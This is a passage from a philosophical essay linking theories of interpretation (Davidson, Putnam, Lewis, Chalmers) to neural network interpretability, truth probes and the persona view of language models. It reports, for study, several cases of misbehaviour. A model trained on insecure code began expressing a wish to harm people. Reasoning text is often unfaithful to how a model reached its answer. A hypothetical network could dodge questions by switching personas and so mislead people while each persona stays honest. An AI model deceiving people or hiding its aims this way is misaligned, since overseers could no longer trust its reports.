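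Examples won't establish that alien languages are possible either. If Eklund explains an alien sentence in English, it looks like a familiar sentence in an unfamiliar form, and if he explains it in the alien language, his audience can doubt that it means anything. He is right that this difficulty doesn't rule out alien languages, but it makes them very hard to demonstrate.

Davidson could reply that if the explorer knows when each sentence is true, she can perhaps describe those circumstances in English, which by his standards would put her well on the way to a translation. Eklund allows that familiar languages might express every proposition, if sentences true in exactly the same circumstances count as expressing the same one. English would then miss only how the alien sentences are put together. But Davidson can't treat that as a minor omission, because he requires a theory of meaning to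 derive endlessly many sentences from a finite stock of words. So their disagreement depends on whether the explorer could write the rules of the language in English. Davidson can call the language translatable if she could, but otherwise it would be a counterexample to his conclusion, since she would know it was a language from speaking it.

We may be able to add alien words to English by stipulation. Suppose that angels use the word "flurg", and we stipulate that our new word F refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund replies that F still wouldn't represent its referent in the same way. Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that a more careful stipulation could also give F the relevant structure, so that no language is alien in Eklund's sense. He grants that such stipulations may be impossible in practice. Even if they worked, an interpreter could fill a dictionary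 with them and still not know what the angels were talking about.

Richardson concludes that we should look for alienness in the mind instead. On his account, a language is alien if understanding it directly, by simply thinking the thought the speaker expresses, requires mental resources that people don't use for human languages. We could know *that* an angel's sentence means such and such and still be unable to think the thought it expresses. Edward's child at the chessboard is in a similar position, and Davidson's argument doesn't rule this out.

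### When only part of a language resists

Davidson has a separate argument about languages that we could translate only in part, which seem a more realistic prospect. People who assent to a sentence that we have translated as "Whales are fish" may have a false belief about whales, or the word we translated as "fish" may cover anything with fins that lives in the sea. As with the yawl, an interpreter can make sense of what they say by adjusting either the belief or the meaning she attributes to them. Davidson holds that no principle or evidence can force her to attribute the difference to their concepts rather than their opinions. He concludes that partial failure of translation gives no solid meaning to the idea of a different scheme. He doesn't infer that everybody shares one scheme, because that claim makes sense only if it also makes sense to say that schemes differ.

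But a blurred line can still have clear cases on each side. Nobody can say exactly where a hill becomes a mountain, but Everest is clearly a mountain. If the whale people also have a word that they apply consistently to some sea creatures and not others, and we can't find what those creatures have in common, it would be unreasonable to call this a difference of opinion, because we lack the concept and so have no opinion on the matter.

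Davidson can accept much of this. He says that one language may have simple predicates that no predicate in another matches, and that we can be clear about such failures of translation when they are local, because we understand so much of the surrounding language. So he doesn't rule out a concept that people lack. He denies that any number of such concepts would add up to a different conceptual scheme, but that matters less to an interpreter than whether she can find them.

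### Thought and a shared world

Davidson had another reason to doubt that there could be a mind that no interpreter could understand. When a rabbit runs past and somebody comes to believe that a rabbit is there, the causes of his belief include the rabbit, the light it reflects and the image on his retina. Something has to make the belief about the rabbit rather than the light. Ellis reports that Davidson's answer is triangulation, a process that involves both the subject and an interpreter. Roughly, a second creature reacts to the same rabbit and to the first creature's response, and the rabbit, unlike the image on either creature's retina, is the cause that their reactions have in common.

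Davidson concludes from considerations like these that only creatures that communicate with others can think, so a mind that had never communicated with anyone would have no thoughts to translate. But it is hard to believe that a dog has no thoughts when it hears its owner's car and goes to the door. Something other than communication may settle what a belief is about, such as what the belief helps the animal do.

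Even if Davidson is right, the partner doesn't have to be human. Plutonians could triangulate with each other on things that we can't perceive, and their thoughts would then have definite contents that we couldn't access. Davidson would have to return to his argument about truth to exclude that case.

### Alien or empty

Suppose a microphone under the ice of a distant moon picks up two streams of clicks. One comes from creatures discussing matters that no human could learn to think about, and the other comes from cracking ice. An interpreter who doesn't know the source of either stream studies both for years. For each, she can produce only a translation that, like the one for the randomly lit lamp, fits all the past signals but doesn't predict later ones.

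If successful interpretation is the only evidence of meaning, she can't tell the creatures from the ice. She could credit meaning only to what she has managed to interpret, but then she will dismiss the creatures along with the ice. If she allows that something she can't interpret may still have meaning, she has no grounds for dismissing the ice. The very short argument that Davidson rejected amounts to choosing the first option by definition. Critics who accuse him of verificationism prefer the second. They may well be right that there is a fact about which clicks mean something, but this doesn't help her find it.

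She is in this predicament only because she can translate nothing and has no other kind of evidence. If she could translate even a tenth of one stream, she would have a reason to take the rest of it seriously. She might also learn something by scrambling the clicks and watching whether anything under the ice behaves differently, though this could show that the clicks had an effect without showing what they meant.

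### From speakers to single directions

Davidson is writing about speakers, who hold sentences true and have beliefs and intentions. A language model that produces fluent English doesn't look like a case of total failure of translation, but its fluency may not show that we can translate it. Mahant points out that we can imagine aliens who utter our sentences but express alien propositions with them, and mentions Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's proposal that the contents of AI outputs may be alien in this way. A follower of Davidson would ask what makes the propositions different if the aliens accept and reject the same sentences as we do in the same circumstances. This reply is strong against anyone who thinks that behaviour and surroundings fix meaning, but weaker against someone who expects the internal computation to matter as well.

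Davidson's argument doesn't directly apply to a single direction inside a network. A direction has no beliefs that could be largely true, so the phrase "largely true but not translatable" doesn't apply to it. The argument therefore can't show that every direction must match some human concept, or that a direction with no match must be meaningless.

His remark about local breakdowns is more helpful, at least as an analogy. Suppose a researcher understands most of the features around a puzzling direction, and knows which inputs activate it and what changes when she alters it. She can then make a specific and intelligible claim that the network draws a distinction she has no word for. If she understood nothing else about the network, she would have much less reason to think the direction represented anything.

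## When too many interpretations fit

Davidson allowed that an interpreter might find no charitable reading of a subject. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the opposite problem, that an interpreter can always find a great many readings that make the subject equally right, so the interpreter can't use charity to choose among them.

### Scrambling three sprinters

Suppose people talk only about the sprinters Usain Bolt, Asafa Powell and Justin Gatlin, and say only whether each is Jamaican. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, a four-year-old called Maddy attaches all three names to the wrong men. She also thinks "is Jamaican" describes whoever is standing in the outside or middle lane, who at that moment are Gatlin and Bolt.

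| Word | What an adult means | What Maddy means |
|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Bolt | Gatlin |
| "Powell" | Powell | Bolt |
| "Gatlin" | Gatlin | Powell |
| "is Jamaican" | Bolt and Powell | Gatlin and Bolt |

Maddy takes "Bolt is Jamaican" to be about Gatlin and his lane, and on that reading it is true. "Powell is Jamaican" also comes out true for her, and "Gatlin is Jamaican" comes out false, just as they do for the adult. Maddy and the adult could agree about every sentence and still mean something different by every word.

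This doesn't depend on a lucky arrangement of lanes. Take any way of shuffling the objects, and write $\sigma(x)$ for the object that takes the place of $x$. Then reinterpret every name $a$ and every predicate $P$ as follows:

$$\text{new referent of } a = \sigma(\text{old referent of } a)$$

$$\text{things } P \text{ now applies to} = \{\sigma(x) : P \text{ used to apply to } x\}$$

"Bolt is Jamaican" is now true if $\sigma(\text{Bolt})$ is in the shuffled set, which is the case exactly when Bolt was in the original set. Words for relations work the same way with pairs. If "is faster than" originally held between Bolt and Powell, it holds between Gatlin and Bolt in Maddy's version. Words like "not", "and" and "every" keep their meanings, so longer sentences keep their truth values too. Three objects allow six arrangements, including the original, and ten objects allow more than three million.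 The names can also refer to things other than people. The same three sentences keep their truth values if the names refer to the numbers 3, 5 and 4 and "is Jamaican" means "is odd".

Davidson's requirement that a theory of meaning hold as a law doesn't rule out such readings. In 1981 Putnam gave a reinterpretation of "A cat is on a mat" that covers every possible situation. Where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual referents. In all other situations, they refer to things that make the sentence false. The sentence is then true in exactly the same situations as under its usual reading, so an interpreter couldn't detect the difference by changing the scene and asking the speaker again.

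A natural response is that "Bolt" refers to Bolt because his races and photographs led people to use the name. Putnam answered that this account is "just more theory", since it adds sentences containing words like "cause", and anyone can scramble those words too. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that an interpretation has to conform to the causal constraint itself, not just make a description of the constraint true. Similarly, a tenant who has promised to be quiet after ten can't keep the promise by playing the drums and reinterpreting "quiet". Lewis admits that a sceptic who keeps asking how the words of the last answer got their reference will never lose the debate, but he doesn't think this makes the sceptic right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, Putnam eventually rejected the argument.

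Researchers who study networks already use a causal constraint. If they label a dictionary entry "suspension bridge" because passages about suspension bridges activate it, they can't swap that label with "recipe" without contradicting their observations. The permutation argument would worry them much more if they knew only how the entries affect one another, not which inputs activate them.

### The rock that computes everything

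In 1988 Putnam made a similar argument about computation. He claimed that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, which is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows which.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes how to map a rock's physical states onto those of a machine that alternates between states A and B. Outside radiation keeps altering the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can label its condition in each minute from 12:00 to 12:07 as $s_1$ through $s_7$. If A stands for "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B for "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA. Other groupings would make the same seven minutes fit other machines.

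Chalmers replies that implementation also depends on what the rock *would* do. A device that implements the machine must go from any state that counts as A to one that counts as B, however it reached the first state. If a cloud had moved at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that isn't on the list. If the machine also has states C and D that it doesn't reach on this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

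Chalmers then finds this reply too weak by itself. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that steps reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which is any part that stays where it is set. We can match the clock's run with the dial at 1 to the sequence the machine actually goes through. We can match its run with the dial at 2 to a sequence starting from a state the machine hasn't reached, and continue until no states are left. All the "would" statements are then true, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each can only follow a fixed sequence from its starting state.

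Trivial interpretations are harder to construct for a system that takes inputs. But a device with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs still implements every automaton that would give the same outputs. For example, a box that logs every number typed into it and always prints zero would count as implementing a program that checks whether each number is prime and then prints zero regardless.

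Chalmers's remedy is to divide the machine's states into parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the machine's rules require. A device could still meet these requirements trivially, but only if every region carried a record of all the others. With three regions, the device would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as large. Chalmers admits that such a device is still logically possible and would like a condition that excludes it.

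He also suspects that the demand for separate regions is too strict, because an ordinary computer can move a stored value within its memory. It is certainly too strict for a neural network whose features overlap in superposition. But Chalmers shows that if any global mapping may define the parts, the extra structure rules nothing out and the old trick works again. A researcher therefore needs another limit on how she matches a network's numbers to the parts of an algorithm.

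In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers Chalmers with the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton, which is the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run. This may matter to someone asking whether a system has a mind at a given moment, but it matters less to an interpreter who wants to know what the system would do with a different input, because a trace covers only one run. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at once, so even a demanding definition of implementation may leave the interpreter with more than one automaton.

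### Better candidates for meaning

One could object that "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" isn't a proper kind of state. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Lewis thinks there is such a distinction and uses it against the permutation argument.

On his view, some things and classes are better candidates for meaning than others because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in the world. He ranks the class of silver things above the class of metal things, followed by green things and then grue things, a class that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. The right interpretation best balances making the subject's theory true against giving its words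 good referents. The cherry reading of "cat" does badly on this test because its referent changes with what is on mats and trees.

Lewis's proposal doesn't settle every case. He says that undetached rabbit-parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all, so "Gavagai" may stay ambiguous. He accepts some indeterminacy of that kind and only wants to rule out the wild readings.

The proposal also requires classes to be natural or arbitrary in themselves, as van Fraassen (1997) notes in *Putnam's Paradox*. Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "medieval-sounding". Perhaps "natural" just means natural to us. Lewis answers that physics discovers the most natural properties, such as mass and charge, and that other classes are more natural the shorter their definitions in those terms. A definition of "cat" in terms of physics would be very long, but he thinks a definition of a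 thoroughly miscellaneous class would be far longer.

This answers the objection in principle. But nobody can write out the physical definition of a cat and compare its length with a rival's, so in practice an interpreter relies on her intuition about which classes are natural. That is fairly safe with human strangers, who notice roughly the same things, but less so with a network trained on infrared satellite images. The network may group together fields that look nothing alike to her but reflect the same wavelengths. That class would be natural by Lewis's standard, but her intuition would count against it. A network might also learn a class that is unnatural by both standards, such as documents from one badly formatted website. Lewis allows an interpretation to assign unnatural referents when there is good reason, and evidence that the network uses the class would be a good reason. It is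 therefore sensible to use naturalness to choose between interpretations that fit the evidence equally well, but not to dismiss a strange interpretation that the evidence supports.

### What an irrational agent wants

Desires raise the same problem in a more practical form. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$, which scores each possible action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$, and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

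They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so Chalmers's requirement about counterfactuals can't narrow things down any further. Suppose that a woman always takes the stairs and never the lift. These pairs all predict it, along with everything else she does:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest score | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
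| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest score | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: produces her actual behaviour whatever the scores | 0 for everything |

The rewards in the table are degenerate, because the observer has simply read them off her behaviour. A sensible interpretation would say something like "she wants to keep fit, but she is lazy on Mondays". That interpretation also has a mirror image. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

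$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

A woman who tries imperfectly to get fit behaves exactly like a woman who wants to be unfit and fails in a corresponding way.

Preferring the simplest interpretation doesn't single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The degenerate pairs take only a few more lines of code than the behaviour, so they are all close to the minimum. The mirror image of the sensible pair needs little more than two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't separate those two either.

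The sensible pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to specify how far each choice reflects a preference and how far it reflects a bias, which the behaviour alone doesn't settle. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence what they will pay for goods. The effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include its size in each case. This part of the argument is informal. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because somebody could invent one in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

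People still judge each other's aims quite well and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", which they can't have learned from observation alone. Charity is an assumption of this sort. Lewis's principle that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for his movements excludes the anti-rational planner. But it allows the degenerate rational planner, since a person can't make a mistake if all she wants is to do whatever she does. To exclude that reading, an interpreter needs Lewis's other principle, that Karl desires roughly what the interpreter thinks he should. An interpreter has much less reason to assume this about a network than about a person.

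Looking inside the subject might help, because the result concerns only what a planner does, not how. Finding one part of a network that scores the options and another that picks one of them would be evidence against the indifferent planner. The sign of the scores would be harder to settle, because picking the option with the highest value and picking the one with the lowest penalty can be the same computation described in two ways.

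### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interventions are supposed to give a researcher better evidence than behaviour alone. Suppose she thinks a network calculates the same intermediate result as some algorithm. She runs the network on one input, replaces the part of its activation that seems to hold the result with the corresponding part from another input, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs match. If they always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

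To find the right part of an activation, researchers train an alignment map. This is a reversible function that rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers, with the result in one block of the list. Usually they allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the axes. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit any algorithm matches any network, under five assumptions:

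1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to lay out the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can recover the input from the activation and then supply a replacement that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. As with the box that prints zero and keeps a log, a complete record of the inputs lets an outsider impose almost any computation on the system.

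The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried. They trained a small three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of inputs either both matched or both differed. The natural algorithm for this task checks each pair and then compares the answers. Linear maps fitted that algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network keeps its intermediate results. With non-linear maps, however, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

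They found a similar pattern in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models were given a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi give something to somebody, which they should complete with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate result, the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights. They could also match it to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it with almost perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

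So high accuracy on interventions doesn't show that a network uses an algorithm, because the map may be carrying out the algorithm itself. But one match failed in the small network, where accuracy stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that starts by copying the first input. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough, since the network does seem to retain that input.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

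*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the trouble comes only from exotic maps, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first listed the network's circuits (subsets of its neurons and connections), ran each one on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

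They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that might hold the algorithms' intermediate results. Both algorithms passed every intervention test, and together they fit the network in 159 different ways.

Some of these explanations may be compatible, since a network with spare neurons may contain two circuits that can each perform the task. But that can't account for hundreds of interpretations of the same circuit, which assign different gates to the same neurons.

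These networks are tiny, and their task has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, so unusually many interpretations can fit. It isn't clear what happens in larger models. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as they trained a network on more logic gates at once, though only up to four gates, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons to spare. A large language model has far more neurons, but it also uses them for far more tasks. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

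### Which restrictions help

Requiring maps to be linear stops researchers from matching everything to everything. There is also a reason for this requirement that doesn't depend on human taste, which is that each layer of a network starts with weighted sums and so can use a property directly if it lies along a direction. But some properties may not be stored this way, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear ones. A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss these and may conclude that they are absent. Linear maps can also contribute to the match themselves, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task. Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer either, because Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches using plain groups of neurons, with no learned map.

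**Simplicity** is harder to defend. Preferring the simplest map that works would exclude the most contrived ones, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. In Armstrong and Mindermann's case, preferring simplicity favours the wrong answers. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation either, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. It seems reasonable to use simplicity to choose between otherwise equally good explanations, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a discovery about the network.

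**Generalization to new inputs** has the best justification, because it follows from the interpretation itself. An algorithm that finds the recipient in a sentence should work whatever the people are called. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, accuracy was low, although the same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names. Testing only new sentences would have missed this failure, so researchers have to decide which differences between inputs matter. This partly brings back the question of what counts as natural, but the question is more manageable here because the proposed algorithm determines which differences shouldn't matter.

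None of these restrictions rules out readings that make the same predictions in every case. Scrambled reference generalizes perfectly, and so does the reading on which the woman wants to be unfit. Méloux and colleagues point out that a researcher might not care, if she only wants an explanation to help her predict and control the network. That seems right for most questions about logic gates. It is not safe when the question is what a system wants, because somebody who tries to help the system get it will do opposite things depending on whether she attributes $R$ or $-R$ to it.

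## Attributing beliefs and desires to a language model

A researcher choosing between $R$ and $-R$ for a language model needs to know what the model is aiming at, and she can't learn that from a list of its active concepts. Propositional interpretability aims to find this out, and Chalmers sets it a concrete goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would be a separate system that takes in the facts about a model's computation and lists the model's propositional attitudes as they change. For a model playing chess, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with credence (degree of belief) 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

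A complete log would never end, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most important ones. Even this shorter log is a long way off. Many models write out their reasoning in English before they answer, but this text is often inaccurate about why the model gave its answer, so it can't be relied on as a log.

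Like Lewis and unlike Davidson, Chalmers lets an interpreter use computational facts as evidence, including facts about a network's internal mechanisms. He thinks the interpreter may also need facts about the network's surroundings. In a thought experiment of Putnam's, people on a distant planet use "water" to mean a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. If the same is true of AI systems, two models could run identical computations but have beliefs about different things. When a researcher doesn't know the surroundings, Chalmers would settle for a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

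### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave a well-known example of what we can miss by looking only at behaviour. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour of typing and storing them all in a machine. Each time somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed and printed so far, and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as its programmers on any subject, but Block concluded that it had no intelligence of its own, because it only looks up replies.

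Davidson's interpreter could easily interpret this machine. Its answers would stay consistent even if she changed the subject or rephrased her questions, because the programmers made sure of it. If she opened it up, however, she would find nothing that functions as a belief about Paris. The machine answers "What is the capital of France?" from one entry and "Which city does the French president live in?" from another, and changing the first entry has no effect on the second.

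Nobody could build the machine, because even if the person typing had only ten possible remarks at each turn, a conversation of thirty turns would need $10^{30}$ branches. A follower of Davidson can therefore reply that anything that talks this well in the real world must be doing more than looking things up. That seems right for a system as a whole, but a language model might still rely on stored answers for some questions and not others, and its replies to familiar questions wouldn't show which answers were stored.

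Interventions can help us decide whether to attribute a belief to a language model. In one experiment, activation patching pointed to a middle layer of the model GPT-J, and Chalmers describes how researchers then retrained that layer so that the model answered "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which wouldn't have happened if each answer were stored separately. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. The researchers had apparently changed something more general than a stored answer but less general than a person's belief about where the tower is.

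### The network and the character

A novelist can make a character say "I have never seen the sea" without believing it of herself. The "I" in a language model's replies may also be something like a character, which raises the question of whose beliefs the replies express.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, defend this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. A language model first learns to predict how all sorts of documents continue. To do that well, it has to model the people in them, including their beliefs and aims. Its developers then train it further on conversations between a user and a helpful "Assistant". The paper argues that this training mostly refines how the model represents the Assistant. Users are therefore dealing mainly with the Assistant, and it makes sense to ask what the Assistant believes and wants, even if it makes no sense to ask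 this about the network.

The view explains some odd results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common, but a person who slips security holes into someone else's program is more likely than most to be malicious. The effect disappears if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, since a person who supplies what was asked for needn't be malicious.

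The rival view is that the network is an agent with its own aims. Its proponents picture the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the network plays the Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons and could stop. An interpreter who knew everything about the Assistant would then know what the system normally does, but not what it wants. At the opposite extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no aims.

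Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that counts against the second extreme. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who promises to toss a coin and ask for a dice probability if it lands heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off before giving the result. The model completed it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was writing the user's words and not the Assistant's. Across fifty variants with different tasks and with the sides of the coin assigned differently, it generally favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred in other tests. Before its Assistant training, the same model usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

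A believer in the shoggoth can say that the network has acquired preferences, but it is also possible that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes, or that the network has learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Other evidence counts against a strong version of the shoggoth. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a plain text predictor would. Marks and colleagues remain unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains.

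One of their hypothetical cases shows how an interpreter could go wrong even if the network isn't alien. Suppose a network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Alice is never asked who won, and Bob really doesn't know. A charitable interpreter would be right to call both characters honest, but the system as a whole would mislead people.

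Charity is easier to justify for the Assistant than for the network. Lewis assumed that Karl learns from evidence as we do and shares our basic values. This is at least plausible for the Assistant, because it is a character that the network assembled from human writing, but that origin gives no reason to assume the same about the network itself.

### Four conditions for a belief

Researchers who want to know what a network itself takes to be true have mostly examined its internal representations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four conditions that a representation should satisfy to count as belief-like.

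| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation marks statements correctly on subjects where the model should know the answer |
| Coherence | It respects logic, and rewording a statement doesn't change the mark |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for cities, numbers, plants and everything else |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output, in the way that a thinker relies on a belief |

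All four come in degrees. Accuracy is a testable form of the principle of charity. Researchers begin with obvious matters, as Quine's linguist does, because nobody can check a model's beliefs about free will against the right answer. Lewis would have the interpreter attribute reasonable beliefs, including reasonable mistakes, but Herrmann and Levinstein require true ones, partly because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should have picked up from training on much of the internet.

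Uniformity is required largely for the researcher's benefit. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense. But a researcher couldn't use what she had learned from statements about cities to find out what the model thinks about anything else. She would need a new theory for each subject to tell her where to look.

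### What the truth probes found

Early probes for truth did well on accuracy but badly on coherence. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "Penguins can fly". Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues had started from coherence, looking for something in the activations that gives consistent answers to a statement and its negation. This needs no labels, but properties other than truth also pass the test. One such property is whether most Westerners believe the statement, since if they do, they mostly disbelieve its negation.

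Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark found better evidence that some models represent truth along a single direction. To test whether a model uses this direction, they asked it whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true and shifted its activation along the direction towards "false". This affected its answer. However, the direction for ordinary statements about cities seemed to differ from the direction for negated ones.

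Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that there are two directions. The general direction, $t_G$, separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other, $t_P$, also separates them, but it points the opposite way for negated statements. Write $\tau = 1$ for a true statement and $\tau = -1$ for a false one, and $p = 1$ for an ordinary statement and $p = -1$ for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

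$$\tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

If a probe sees only ordinary statements, $p$ is always 1, so it can't separate the two directions and learns something like their sum. For a true negated statement, the activation moves along $t_G - t_P$ instead, and the probe's reading is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

So the probe works on negated statements if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and labels true statements false and false ones true if $t_P$ is longer.

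Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this pattern when they examined a 32-layer Llama model layer by layer. Bürger and colleagues had examined only layer 12. Probes trained on ordinary statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation connected with truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third. In deeper layers, $t_G$ became dominant and the probes handled negation correctly. The two-dimensional arrangement therefore looks like a stage in the model's processing rather than its settled way of representing truth.

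This is evidence of coherence, at least in the later layers and for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues found weaker evidence when the model had to work something out. For arithmetic and for statements about how many cities on a list are in Germany, truth became readable only in much later layers, and the probes became less reliable as the number of steps grew. Merely instructing the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had reported that probes trained on simple statements generalise well to logical combinations of them, though only in capable models.

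Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested uniformity across a wider range of domains. A probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as truths of definition, logic, fiction or ethics, worked well on the other four but was nearly useless for detecting flattery. To collect examples of flattery, they asked a large Llama model science questions, then asked them again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and had already chosen an answer. They kept cases in which the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. Probes trained on the other domains could barely distinguish these from cases where the model kept its answer, scoring about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

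A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, including flattery, so some direction generalises even though probes trained on single domains failed to find it. But when Ying and colleagues pushed activations along this general direction, the model's answers got slightly worse. Pushing along a direction specific to one domain made the model more confident of correct answers. So neither kind of direction clearly satisfies both uniformity and use, because the general one shows little sign of use and the specific ones aren't uniform across domains. Marks and Tegmark's evidence of use doesn't remove this difficulty, because they tested only factual statements.

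### Belief or acceptance

A woman packing for a walk in the mountains may think rain is unlikely but still plan as though it were certain, taking a waterproof, allowing extra time and choosing the lower path. Philosophers say that she accepts that it will rain but doesn't believe it. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, so she might plan for sunshine if she were only walking to the shops. Belief is supposed to depend on the evidence, not the stakes.

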